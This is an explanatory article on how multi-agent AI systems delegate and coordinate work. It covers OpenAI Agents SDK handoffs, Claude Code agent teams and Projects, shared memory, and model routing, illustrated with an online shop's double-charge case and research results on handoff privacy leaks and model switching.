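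Codex seems to have become less cautious soon afterwards, though the evidence comes from an independent blog, not OpenAI. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), published in late June, describes a "proactive" setting that lets Codex start sub-agents without being asked. Users can combine it with a token budget, which is 50,000 in one example. When the budget runs out, the main agent has to work with whatever its sub-agents have finished. It is unclear whether the proactive setting has become the default.

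Codex may also be moving towards forks. In March, *Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2* (Vaughan, 2026) listed an experimental option called "fork_context". Its name suggests that it lets a new agent start with its parent's conversation. At the time, users had to turn it on themselves.

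## How do customer-service agents hand a conversation to one another?

A specialist agent in customer service, unlike a coding sub-agent, is often the best one to answer the user directly, so many developers let it take over the conversation. OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer kit that replaced Swarm, has a built-in handoff for this.

### How a transfer works

An agent hands off a conversation by calling a tool, just as it would to look up an order. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of an agent that can transfer customers to a Refund Agent by calling a tool named transfer_to_refund_agent. The tool's description can include a line from the developer about when to use it.

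The program then swaps in the refund agent's instructions and tools, as in OpenAI's 2024 tutorial, and switches models if the developer has chosen a different one for refunds. The tool's result is only the new agent's name. The first agent does not wait for a report, because it has no further part in the reply.

Each destination has its own transfer tool, so the model picks a specialist by picking a tool. Developers can hide a transfer tool when it doesn't apply, for example when the department it leads to is closed. OpenAI also recommends adding a standard passage about handoffs to each agent's instructions, because models respond more reliably when their prompts mention handoffs.

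The specialist stays active for the rest of the turn. When the customer writes again, the developer's program has to select which agent gets the message. If the program always starts with the triage agent, even a one-word answer to the refund agent's question would go back through triage.

Handoffs can also leave gaps in a system's automatic checks, which OpenAI calls guardrails. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final reply. If a developer attaches an input guardrail to the refund agent, it won't run when the triage agent transfers a customer there. OpenAI recommends attaching mid-chain checks to tools, such as the one that issues refunds.

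### What the next agent sees

By default, the new agent receives the entire conversation, including earlier tool calls and their results, so customers don't have to explain everything again. This also means that a refund agent, for example, sees everything the customer told the previous agent, including details irrelevant to the refund.

A developer can use an input filter, a function that changes the conversation history before the next agent receives it. The SDK includes a filter that removes all tool calls, which OpenAI uses in an example with an agent that answers frequently asked questions. That agent probably doesn't need order records, but a refund agent does, and with the same filter it would have to look up the order again.

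The developer can also require the model to give a structured reason for the transfer, such as "duplicate_charge" with a priority of "high". The program can log these fields before the refund agent takes over. They don't determine the destination or replace the conversation history. A filter that removes every tool call should also hide them from the refund agent, because they are part of the transfer call.

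Another setting combines the past turns into a single message, which opens with a line introducing the conversation between the user and the previous agent. OpenAI calls this message a summary, but by default it is a numbered list of the earlier messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code compiles the list, without using a model to select what matters. Developers can substitute their own function to shorten it. Even without shortening, combining the turns may help the new agent distinguish its own replies from the previous agent's, since both are labeled "assistant" in an ordinary history.

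OpenAI has changed its mind about whether folding should be the default. It switched folding on in version 0.6.0, in November 2025. OpenAI had evaluated the change and thought it worked better, but advised developers to test it before using it in production. The contributor jhills20 (2025) proposed the code, and within two days of its acceptance a user posted an example in which the next agent received every tool call twice, once in the folded message and once in its original form. Another user had noticed the larger context and assumed it was intentional.

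Version 0.7.0 made folding optional again, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. The duplication may have been one reason. In June 2026, the code in OpenAI's *Run config* still described folding as a beta feature, off by default while the company stabilised it, so the default was to pass on the full history in its original form. The SDK changes often, and OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 on 24 November, so developers should check the setting in the version they install.

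### A manager that keeps the conversation

An agent can call specialist agents as tools and write the reply itself instead of transferring the customer. OpenAI calls this agent a manager. Coding assistants use sub-agents in much the same way. The same specialist can either take over the conversation or be called as a tool. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* includes a refund agent among its examples of agents used as tools.

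OpenAI recommends a manager when one agent should combine the work of several specialists or apply the same guardrails to everything. Handoffs are a better fit when the specialist should answer directly rather than through the manager. By default, a handoff passes on everything unless the developer filters it, while a specialist working for a manager gets only what the manager includes in its request.

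Suppose a customer tells an online shop that their card was charged twice for an £80 order. They ask the shop not to name the item in any email, because it is a present for their partner, who reads the same inbox. The billing agent can refund up to £50, and an escalation agent can approve larger amounts.

With handoffs, the triage agent looks up the order, finds two charges and transfers the customer to billing, giving "duplicate charge" as the reason. The billing agent reads the complaint and the order record, then checks the payment records. The second charge is a mistake, but £80 is over the billing agent's limit, so it transfers the customer to escalation. The escalation agent can read everything so far, including the request about the present. It issues the refund and writes the reply.

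When a manager agent coordinates the others, the customer deals only with the manager. The manager asks the billing agent to check whether the order was charged twice. The billing agent confirms that it was and reports that the refund needs approval. The manager then asks the escalation agent to approve £80 for a confirmed duplicate charge. If the manager doesn't mention that the order is a present, and the escalation agent's refund tool sends a confirmation email, the email could name the item.

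| | With handoffs | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | The customer's message and the order record | The whole conversation, plus each specialist's report |
| Billing agent | The message, the order record and the reason for the transfer | The manager's request and the payment records |
| Escalation agent | All of that, plus the payment records and the second reason | The manager's second request |
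| Who knows about the present? | All three agents | The manager, and any specialist it tells |
| Who writes the reply? | The escalation agent | The manager |

The manager design has a privacy advantage when the customer mentions something the billing agent doesn't need. But the manager has to work out which details each specialist needs and relay the outcome accurately. If the escalation agent reports that the money will arrive within ten working days, the manager could shorten this to "ten days". That mistake is less likely when the escalation agent replies to the customer directly.

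### When the facts survive but the rules don't

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls summary collapse, in which an agent's summary keeps the facts the next agent needs for its task but drops the conditions on using them. Leaving out the request about the present would be an example.

Wang and colleagues wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and customer support. These contain 72 markers, which are phrases that limit how an agent should use a fact. Of these, 24 limit who may receive a fact, 24 forbid disclosing something, 14 signal uncertainty, such as "not confirmed", and 10 note that someone shared a fact privately. Language models turned each scenario into a handoff message. Another model scored each marker as 1 if the message preserved it, 0.75 if the message paraphrased it, 0.35 if the message weakened it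 and 0 if the message omitted it. It scored the facts needed for the task in the same way.

| Model writing the handoff | Markers, five ordinary formats | Markers, 40-word limit | Markers, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With the 25-word limit, between 25% and 39% of the markers disappeared completely, depending on the model, while the facts came through almost intact. A more capable model did no better, scoring 0.53 for markers and 0.98 for facts. Notes about private sources scored lowest, at 0.29 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek, while signs of uncertainty scored 0.48 and 0.38. In a shop, if a sign of uncertainty is lost, the next agent might treat a suspected double charge as confirmed and refund it without checking.

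The high scores in the first column come from conversations that average only 29 words. Many of the handoffs were longer than the conversations they described, and GPT-5-mini's open-ended handoffs were about three times as long. Real service conversations are much longer, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what a real summary would lose. But the pattern seems to extend beyond these scenarios. When Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 records written by other researchers, the marker score under compression fell to 0.28.

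OpenAI's default handoff avoids this loss because it passes on the customer's words unchanged. The loss is more likely when a manager sends requests to its specialists, or when a developer has replaced the history with a short summary.

#### Do missing markers lead to leaks?

Wang and colleagues gave an agent a sensitive fact and varied only the wording of the rule that came with it. With no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 tests. Telling it to "use discretion" reduced the number of leaks only to 35. Asking it to consider not disclosing the fact reduced the number to 6, and stating plainly that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2. DeepSeek's count also fell sharply once the wording mentioned disclosure. These counts include only the forbidden phrases and listed variants. When a model also counted paraphrases and broader hints, GPT-5-mini's totals were 48, 44, 10 and 8,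 in the same order.

A single agent can leak too. When Wang and colleagues gave one agent the original conversation with all its markers and no handoff, GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 tests and DeepSeek in 11. With a handoff that contained an explicit rule, they leaked in 2 and 1. But the researchers wrote that rule themselves, in clearer language than the original conversation, and a model's summary might have dropped it, so the results don't show that handoffs are safer than single agents. The choice of model also matters, since a more capable model given the original conversation leaked in only 1 of 48 tests.

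They also tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Leaks, GPT-5-mini | Leaks, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions and formats meant to protect the rules | 58 of 288 | 42 of 288 |
| Software that deletes forbidden phrases | 0 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| A correct list of who may receive each fact | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The same list with 10% of labels wrong | 4 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| The same list with 30% of labels wrong | 11 of 48 | 15 of 48 |

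The zeros for deleting phrases are misleading because they count only exact matches with the phrases and their listed variants. An agent can avoid the words "immigration lawyer" and still reveal that someone has a legal appointment. Two outside reviewers checked 130 of these outputs and agreed that 10 still leaked.

The list of permitted audiences worked best, but the researchers built it from their own correct answers. A shop would need software that recognises "don't name it in any email" as a rule and attaches it to the right fact. The results with wrong labels suggest that such software could be useful without being perfect, but it would have to be fairly accurate. Wrong labels also made agents withhold facts they needed for the task.

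A chain of handoffs can make the loss worse. When each agent recalled only part of what it had received, the marker score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. When each agent received the whole previous message, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Leaks didn't rise steadily along the chain, because later agents sometimes lost the sensitive fact along with the rule. A shop that monitors only for leaks would miss this loss of information that its agents might need.

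### When a different model takes over

A shop could save money by running triage on a cheap model and handing difficult cases to a stronger one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one model continues another's unfinished work. Its main experiment used coding tasks, not service calls. It kept the instructions and tools the same, so it measures only the effect of changing the model, which is just one part of a typical customer-service handoff.

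Ganz and colleagues tested switching between models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real software problems with automatic tests of the solution. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models in both directions at seven points, based on how many steps the first model took when it worked alone on tasks of similar difficulty. The earliest point was the step by which 5% of those runs had finished, and the latest was the step by which half had. The second model always kept the files the first had edited, but the information it received about the earlier work ranged from the full history to nothing.

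The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points. It covers only tasks still unfinished at the switch, so the scores for a model working alone differ between columns.

| What the second model received | Claude, cheap to strong | GPT, cheap to strong | Claude, strong to cheap | GPT, strong to cheap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
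| Summary by the first model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *No switch: cheap model alone* | *60.7%* | *58.7%* | *54.6%* | *63.6%* |
| *No switch: strong model alone* | *79.2%* | *83.7%* | *75.8%* | *85.8%* |

When a strong model took over from a cheap one and inherited the full history, it closed less than half of the gap between the two models. It did better without the history, especially in the GPT pair. A cheap model taking over from a strong one did worse without the history. A plausible explanation is that the cheap model's history contains mistakes that mislead the strong model, while the strong model's history contains reasoning that the cheap model couldn't have produced. Replacing the full history with either kind of summary made a smaller and less consistent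 difference.

When a strong model took over from a weaker one, later switches made it harder to recover. With the full history, the Claude pair fell 7.3 percentage points short of the strong model working alone after early switches and 11.9 points short after later ones. For the GPT pair, the shortfall grew from 11.4 to 19.9 points. When the weaker model took over from the strong one, timing had no consistent effect. Claude's shortfall shrank from 11.3 to 9.3 points, while GPT's grew from 3.7 to 5.8.

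Switching to a stronger model could also cost more than using it from the start. In the Claude pair, a task with a full-history switch cost $1.61 on average, compared with $0.72 for the strong model alone, largely because the long history made each of the strong model's steps more expensive. Discarding the cheap model's work and starting again was better, costing $0.90 including the abandoned work and solving 79.2% of the tasks. In the GPT pair, a full-history switch cost $0.36, less than the $0.47 for the strong model alone.

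Telling the strong model that a different model had done the earlier work helped only a little. In the Claude pair, it raised the share of tasks solved from 69.3% to 70.5%, at a slightly higher cost. If the same holds in customer service, the label on OpenAI's folded history would not be enough to stop an agent from misleading its successor.

Some of these results may not carry over to customer service, because a coding task in SWE-bench is fully described at the start, whereas customers often supply important details as they go. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. In the Claude pair, a strong model that took over with the full history closed 86% of the gap, compared with 47% on the coding benchmark. A cheap model that took over from a strong one kept only 31% of the strong model's advantage, compared with 50% on the coding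 benchmark. The model that took over was the first to have all the requirements, so its ability mattered more.

These conversations were still about programming, mathematics and similar tasks, but they probably resemble a service call more closely. They suggest that a shop should put its stronger model where the customer's problem becomes clear, which will often be after triage. The shop could also test an input filter that passes on the customer's messages and a record of completed actions, but not the first agent's guesses. Without that record, the new agent might refund the customer a second time.

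### Tests with simulated customers

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real customer service, though it tests how well AI can build a service agent, not how well agents hand over conversations. A coding agent receives material a business might have, such as handbooks, old support conversations and spreadsheets. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client. It then has to deliver a working customer-service agent within a budget for each conversation.

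Simulated customers test the service agents that coding agents build, with requests such as cancelling a flight or disputing a fee. A service agent passes a test if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer the right information. Across 53 tasks in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking, the best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built service agents that passed 23.9% of the tests, compared with 82.2% for reference agents designed by experts.

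The gap seems to arise largely because the coding agents searched the records for keywords instead of reading them properly, asked the client almost nothing and kept the first design that ran. A shop that asks a coding assistant to build its support system could therefore end up with a single agent or a chain of handoffs without anyone having compared the two.

Even the expert-designed agents failed almost one test in five. Simulated customers may also be easier or harder to serve than real ones. The headline scores can't show whether handoffs work better than a single agent, because each developer was free to choose either design. A fair comparison would give both designs the same model, tools, budget and customers, and measure how often customers got the right refund and how often they had to repeat themselves.

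## How do agents work as a team, with shared tasks and direct messages?

In an agent team, several agents work at once, pick up tasks from a shared list and message each other directly. They also stay available after finishing a task. By contrast, sub-agents normally report to the agent that started them, and a handoff leaves one agent in charge of the conversation. Anthropic documents Claude Code's version of agent teams in detail.

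### From helpers to teammates

The user's main session becomes the team lead and can't pass that role to another agent. It starts the teammates, each of which is a full Claude Code session with its own context window. Like an ordinary sub-agent, a teammate gets the project's standing instructions and a delegation prompt, but not the lead's conversation.

The team adds a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. Each mailbox is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Any agent can message any other by name, and can look up names in a file that lists the team's members. An agent can't message everyone at once, so it has to send an announcement to each teammate separately.

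A teammate that runs out of work goes idle and automatically sends the lead a notice containing its final answer. A new message gives the teammate more work. The user can also open a teammate's transcript and redirect that teammate without going through the lead, which may then have outdated information about what the teammate is doing.

Teammates and sub-agents have become more alike since Anthropic introduced teams. At the launch, Osmani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Swarms* that sub-agents couldn't talk to each other, but now the ones that Claude has named can. The main remaining difference is that teammates can find their own next task, while the main agent manages all the work of its sub-agents. This difference doesn't hold in every session, because some lack the tools for the task list and their teams have to coordinate through messages alone.

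### A job of four tasks

Suppose a team has to repair the online shop's double-charging bug. The lead starts three teammates, A, B and C, and creates four tasks:

1. Stop the checkout page from resending payments.
2. Make the payment server ignore duplicate requests.
3. List the customers with a double charge.
4. Test the server with duplicate requests. This depends on task 2.

| | Task 1: page | Task 2: server | Task 3: customers | Task 4: tests |
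|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead creates the list | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending, blocked |
| The teammates claim tasks | In progress (A) | In progress (B) | In progress (C) | Pending, blocked |
| C finishes | In progress (A) | In progress (B) | Completed | Pending, blocked |
| A finishes, then B | Completed | Completed | Completed | Pending, open |
| B claims the tests | Completed | Completed | Completed | In progress (B) |
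| B finishes | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |

The lead can assign the tasks or let the teammates claim them. If A and B try to claim task 1 at the same moment, each could see it as pending and start work on it. Claude Code prevents this by locking a file during the claim. A gets the task, and B finds it taken and claims task 2 instead.

While working on the server, B decides that every payment request should carry a unique number so the server can recognise a repeat. The checkout page has to send that number, so B messages A. Claude Code writes the message to A's mailbox file and reports it as sent only if the write succeeds. If the disk is full, for example, B gets an error. Once the message is in the mailbox, A still has to act on it. If B were an unnamed sub-agent, it would have to put the decision in its report and rely on the main agent to tell A.

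C finishes first and looks for more work, but can't claim task 4 because task 2 is still in progress. It goes idle, and its notice gives the lead the list of customers. A finishes next and also goes idle. When B marks task 2 as completed, Claude Code automatically unblocks task 4, and B claims it. The lead could have reserved the tests for C, which didn't write the server code and would probably have been a more independent tester.

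The lock covers only the claiming of a task, not the project's files, so two teammates who edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic advises giving each teammate a different set of files. If the page and server code were in a single file, one teammate should do both repairs.

### When a teammate forgets to mark a task as done

Now suppose B finishes the server code but doesn't update the task list. Task 2 still counts as in progress, so nobody can claim task 4, the tests, even though all the code they need is ready. A and C are idle, and B soon will be too.

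Anthropic lists this as a known limitation. The lead should be able to catch the mistake by comparing B's idle notice with the task list, since B's final answer will presumably describe a finished repair. If the lead doesn't catch it, the user has to check whether the work is done and then correct the status or ask the lead to nudge B.

The lead can also decide too early that the team has finished, and stop while tasks remain. Here, that would leave the user with an untested repair. The user can tell the lead to keep going, but first has to notice that the tests are missing.

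Developers can reduce both risks with hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments. One kind runs when a teammate is about to go idle and can send it back to work with feedback, such as a question to B about any unfinished tasks. Another runs when an agent tries to mark a task as completed, and can block the change. This helps prevent the opposite mistake, in which B marks the server repair as done too early and Claude Code opens the tests before the repair is ready to test.

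### How large a team, and for what?

Anthropic sets no fixed maximum but recommends starting with three to five teammates and giving each five or six tasks. For 15 independent tasks, it suggests three teammates. Each additional teammate uses its own tokens and adds communication. A lead and three teammates form six possible pairs, while a lead and ten teammates form 55. Most pairs may never need to exchange a message, but the lead of a larger team has to set more boundaries between teammates' work correctly. Anthropic gives no measurements to support its recommended sizes.

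A teammate can't start other teammates. Osmani attributes this restriction to concern about endless recursion, runaway costs and the loss of human oversight. A teammate can still start sub-agents, but it has to wait for them to finish if it runs inside the main terminal, which is the default.

Long-lived agents create problems that a short delegation avoids. If the user closes a session and resumes it, the task list is still there but teammates from the main terminal are not, so the lead may message agents that no longer exist. Teammates sometimes stop after an error instead of recovering. The lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself while its teammates are still working on them. At launch, Osmani recommended a mode that restricted the lead to coordination. In its October documentation, Anthropic suggests telling the lead to wait.

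Anthropic recommends starting with a team that does research or review, where nobody has to edit code. One of its examples uses five teammates to investigate a bug, each with a different theory and instructions to disprove the others'. Anthropic argues that a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds a plausible explanation, and expects the theory that survives the debate to be much more likely to be correct. This is reasonable, but Anthropic offers no test results. Teammates also run on the lead's model by default, so all five may overlook the same cause.

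### Teams that nobody requested

A user has to turn agent teams on, but after that a team can form without the user asking for one. When Claude delegates a task, it sometimes names the sub-agent so it can message that agent later. With agent teams on, a named sub-agent normally starts as a teammate, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm. Someone who turned the feature on for one large review could therefore get a team the next time Claude delegates a small search, and pay for the extra tokens.

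There are exceptions for forks, for sub-agents that Claude starts in an isolated copy of the project, and for sessions that run without a user present. A user may also ask for a team and get sub-agents. Both appear in the same panel, so the user can't tell them apart from the panel alone. Turning the feature off affects the next sub-agent that Claude names, but an organisation's settings can override the user's choice.

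### Separate sessions that message each other

Agents can exchange messages without a lead or a task list. Claude Code's cross-session messaging connects sessions that a user has opened separately, and unlike agent teams, it is on by default. According to Anthropic, Claude can look up the user's other sessions and write to one of them, on request or on its own initiative. For example, if Claude changes the format of payment requests in one session, it could warn another session that is building the refund page.

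The message is plain text and never includes the sender's conversation or files. A busy session reads it between tool calls. An idle session starts a new turn, which counts towards the user's allowance like a prompt from the user. Depending on the settings, the receiving session may instead hold the message for the user's approval or refuse it. Claude can also ask for a single notice when another session on the same computer goes idle, so it doesn't have to keep checking on a long test run.

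Two sessions that can wake each other could keep replying forever. Claude Code therefore limits how often one sender can repeat itself, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 messages for Claude to read. Anthropic expects these limits to stop a loop without the user's help.

A user can build something like a team from these parts. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running several Codex threads and being the only link between them, copying bug reports from the support thread into a coding thread. Once Codex threads could start and message others, Groth made one thread in each project an orchestrator that did no building itself. It started a visible thread for each piece of work and brought back questions. This worked fairly well, but Groth still often had to step into individual threads.

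Groth later moved the arrangement to Claude Code sessions on a Mac. Each area of the business has an orchestrator, and another orchestrator above them routes new work and follows up on anything that has stalled. Issues on GitHub, a service for storing and discussing code, define the work, so a person can read the shared record as easily as an agent can.

Groth counts 5,001 commits, or saved sets of changes, across the company's projects in two weeks. This is weak evidence that the design works, because the biggest jump in commits came after a change of both model and coding tool. Before using orchestrators, Groth also often worked for a day or more before saving a commit, so the same amount of work could produce very different counts.

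### One conversation, many cloud sessions

Claude Code Projects provides a ready-made coordinator. Anthropic's Japanese documentation, *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, describes a project as one long-running conversation where the user can send bug reports, questions and tasks as they come up. Claude answers simple questions itself. For larger jobs, it starts a thread or passes the job to one already working in that area.

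Each thread is a separate session with its own context window. It usually runs in the cloud, so it continues after the user closes their laptop. It works on its own branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and reports back when it finishes. The coordinator sees these reports but not every step, so, like an agent that relies on sub-agents, it can overlook an omission. Cursor has a similar design, in which the coordinator plans and delegates but writes no code.

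| | Agent team | Cross-session messaging | Claude Code Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates? | The lead, with teammates claiming tasks | Nobody, unless the user gives a session that role | The project's main conversation |
| What do the agents share? | Usually a task list, plus the project's files and instructions | Only messages, unless they work on the same project | Repositories, files, instructions and memory |
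| How long do the agents last? | Normally until the lead's session ends | As long as the user keeps each session | Cloud threads continue after the laptop closes |

A cloud thread loads the CLAUDE.md instructions in each of the project's repositories, but not the hooks or permission rules in a repository's settings, even though those apply on the user's computer. If the shop relies on a hook to block edits to its payment code, it can't assume that the hook will run in a cloud thread.

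Anthropic recommends using a project when the work has a goal that outlasts one session and keeps producing new tasks, such as applying the same change to many repositories. For a task that fits in one session, it recommends starting a session directly. Projects use up a plan's allowance faster.

### When shared memory goes stale

Every thread in a project starts with the project's memory, so the user only has to explain a decision once. If the decision changes and nobody updates the memory, every later thread will start with the old version.

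*Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a home-made system with a coordinator, parallel agents and shared memory took only a weekend to connect. Keeping the memory accurate was much harder. A stored decision might no longer apply, for instance because a release had moved from Friday to the following Tuesday and the change had reached only one thread. Notes referred to files that someone had since renamed. As the memory grew, searches returned loosely related notes along with the important ones. These problems did not necessarily produce error messages.

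An outdated fact does more damage when more agents are running. Suppose the shop's bank replaces its payment service, but the project memory still contains the old address. One agent would make the mistake once, but ten threads could put the old address into ten branches overnight, and someone would have to inspect them all. A task that B did not mark as completed is also an outdated record, but it is easier to detect because it stops the work, whereas threads using a stale memory continue and may all report success.

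Churchill published this account four days after Anthropic launched Projects. It describes Churchill's own system and gives no count of how often stale facts caused mistakes, so it can't show how common the problem is in Projects. Still, the same problem seems likely to affect any shared memory, because saving a fact doesn't keep it current.

Churchill recommends dating every fact, checking notes against the live system before acting on them, and regularly removing notes that no longer apply. Checking works well for things an agent can look up, such as whether a file still exists, but less well for a decision that people changed in a meeting, unless someone wrote down the change. Dates have limits too, because a note's age doesn't determine whether it is still true. Churchill also advises logging what each thread was told. In the shop's case, the log would show which branches started with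 the old payment address.

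## How does an orchestration layer run many specialised agents and models?

Claude Code has a built-in orchestration layer that enforces the limit on sub-agents and delivers messages between teammates. A company whose agents come from different teams and run on different models needs its own layer, which it can write or rent.

### What the layer does

The table shows the layer's main jobs, using the online shop that charged a customer twice.

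| Job | In the double-charging case |
|---|---|
| Start agents | Start a billing agent with the refund tool and a coding agent with access to the checkout code |
| Route tasks | Send the complaint to billing and the bug to the coding agent |
| Hold state | Record that the refund has gone out, in case the system restarts |
| Retry | Try again if the bank's system doesn't respond |
| Enforce budgets | Stop the coding agent once it has spent $5 |
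| Decide when to stop | Close the case when the customer has a reply and the repair passes its tests |
| Keep traces | Store every agent's messages, tool calls and results |

Retrying an agent can repeat an action that already succeeded. If the billing agent issues a refund and the bank's confirmation gets lost, a layer that simply runs the agent again will refund the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique number would prevent this, just as unique numbers prevent duplicate payments from the checkout page.

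The orchestration layer should enforce budgets in code, because a limit written in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Code can also be faulty, as Claude Code's spending cap was until July.

### Fixed routes and chosen routes

A developer can write the route into the code. In this sketch, the customer picks the type of complaint from a menu:

```
if complaint.type is "duplicate charge":
    report = run(billing_agent, complaint)
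    if report.refund_due > 50:
        run(escalation_agent, report)
else:
    run(general_agent, complaint)
```

Or a model can choose the next agent at every step:

```
history = [complaint]
repeat up to 10 times:
    next = planner_model(history, available_agents)
    if next is "finished":
        send the reply and stop
    result = run(next.agent, next.task)
    add result to history
pass the case to a person
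```

The fixed route is easy to test, and the shop knows in advance roughly what it will cost. But it fails on cases the developer didn't foresee, such as a customer who was charged twice and received the wrong parcel. The planner can send that complaint to two agents in turn. It can also pick the wrong agent or keep finding more to do, so the developer sets the ten-step limit in the code instead of leaving it to the model.

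Many systems use both a model and ordinary code to direct the agents. For example, when Claude writes a script to run dozens of sub-agents, the model designs the route once and the code then follows it.

### Verifiers, message buses and shared stores

Besides sub-agents and teams, another way to organise the work is a generator-verifier system, in which one agent produces a draft and another checks it. The shop could have one agent write the apology to the customer and a second compare it with the order record and the refund policy. If the draft promises a refund in two days but the policy allows ten, the verifier returns it with that correction.

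Anthropic has found that the most common mistake developers make here is not defining what the verifier should check. A verifier told only to judge whether an email is good will approve whatever it gets, so the shop pays for a second agent without getting better emails. The loop can also stall if the generator can't fix the problem, so the layer should cap the number of rounds, then send the case to a person or return the best draft with a warning.

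A message bus uses a router to deliver messages by topic, so the shop could add a fraud agent that subscribes to "duplicate charge" without changing any other agent. Failures are typically silent. If the router files the complaint under "delivery", the billing agent never receives it and the customer waits, but nothing crashes. A timer that alerts a person to any complaint still open after a day would catch this. One message can also set off a chain of others across several agents, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards unless every message carries the same case number.

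A shared store suits an investigation where one agent's discovery changes what another should look for. It also lets the work continue if any single agent stops. But two agents may follow the same lead, or they may keep reacting to each other without finishing. Suppose one agent notes that most double charges happen at 6 p.m., and a second replies that a scheduled program runs at that time. The first adds a chart, the second comments on the chart, and the first revises it. Each reply responds reasonably to the last, but the later ones use up tokens without advancing the investigation.

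Locks and version numbers prevent most duplicate work, but they don't end a loop like this one. To end it, Anthropic recommends a time limit, a rule that stops the work after several rounds without a new finding, or a dedicated agent that decides when the store contains a good enough answer. The time limit is the crudest option and probably the safest, because it doesn't depend on distinguishing a new finding from a reworded old one.

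### Choosing a model for each task

An orchestration layer can also give each agent a different model. Using a strong model to plan the work and cheaper models to carry it out can save money.

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as planners on 400 tasks, including finding the cause of a computer fault and filling in a table from web searches. The planner couldn't use tools or answer by itself, so it had to delegate everything, and it saw only part of the material. It chose a model for each sub-agent from a pool of mostly small, cheap ones, and was given a short description of each.

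GPT-5.4 was the best planner, with an average score of 50.5. The best pool model working alone scored 24.4, so good planning roughly doubled what the small models achieved. Gao and colleagues didn't report how GPT-5.4 scored alone, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to delegate.

A cheap planner can cost more overall. Qwen3-30B often cost more to run than a much larger Qwen model, apparently because weak planners need more exchanges and repeat work, and its average score was lower (25.2 against 40.6). According to a model that graded each run, combining the sub-agents' results was harder across the ten models than dividing the job or assigning the parts.

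### How Symphony-Coord picks an agent

The layer can instead use a router, a small program that picks an agent for each task and learns from the results. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage router in *Symphony-Coord*.

First, the router gives every available agent a quick score. The score combines how well the agent's description matches the task, how often it has succeeded before, and how reliable it has been recently. Only the top three go on to the second stage.

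The router then estimates how well each of the three will do and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose it predicts a score of 0.80 for agent A and has used A hundreds of times, so A's bonus is only 0.02. It predicts 0.70 for agent B but has rarely used it, so B's bonus is 0.15. B gets the task because its total is 0.85 and A's is 0.82. If B does badly, its estimate and bonus both fall, and A gets the next task. Without the bonus, the router might never choose B, even if B had become the better agent.

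Guan and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 100 medical exam questions:

| How the system chose an agent | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| One agent, no choice | 51 |
| At random | 52 |
| Learned choice from all agents | 73 |
| Top of the shortlist, no learned choice | 74 |
| Shortlist and learned choice | 79 |
| Shortlist and learned choice, with each question split into subtasks | 86 |

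With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The large gain comes from having a sensible way to choose, and a simple score achieved about as much of that gain as the learned method did. A team could start with the score and add learning later.

In another test, the number of candidate agents rose from 5 to 100 while the shortlist stayed at three. Accuracy was highest with 20 agents and fell less in large pools than in three other multi-agent systems. Choosing an agent took under 100 milliseconds even with 100 candidates, while the other systems took several hundred milliseconds.

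Lengthening the shortlist probably made the system less accurate. With 20 agents and a shortlist of three, the best agent for the task made the shortlist 81% of the time, and the system answered 86% of questions correctly. With 100 agents and a shortlist of 30, those figures were 99% and 76%. The pool of agents grew along with the shortlist, but accuracy stayed higher when only the pool grew.

Learning helped the router most when an agent broke down. In a simulation based on real response times and error rates, the share of usable responses fell from 89% to 84% with the learning router after a strong agent suddenly got worse. With a copy of the router that had stopped learning, it fell from 90% to 17%. A response counted as usable if it arrived without an error and in the right format, even if its content was wrong.

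The router can also learn to prefer agents that are wrong, which would matter in a real business. Part of its feedback is whether an agent agreed with the majority, so if most agents share a mistake, it learns to favour the ones that make it. Guan and colleagues limit the size of the reward for agreement and suggest outside checks. Agreement is easy to measure on exam questions because they have short, definite answers, which a refund dispute doesn't have.

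### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 complaints, 800 easy and 200 hard. A strong model costs $0.40 per complaint and handles all of them correctly. A cheap model costs $0.05 per complaint and handles every easy one but fails on every hard one. The router costs $0.01 per complaint. These prices are invented.

| | Router | Models | Staff repairs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
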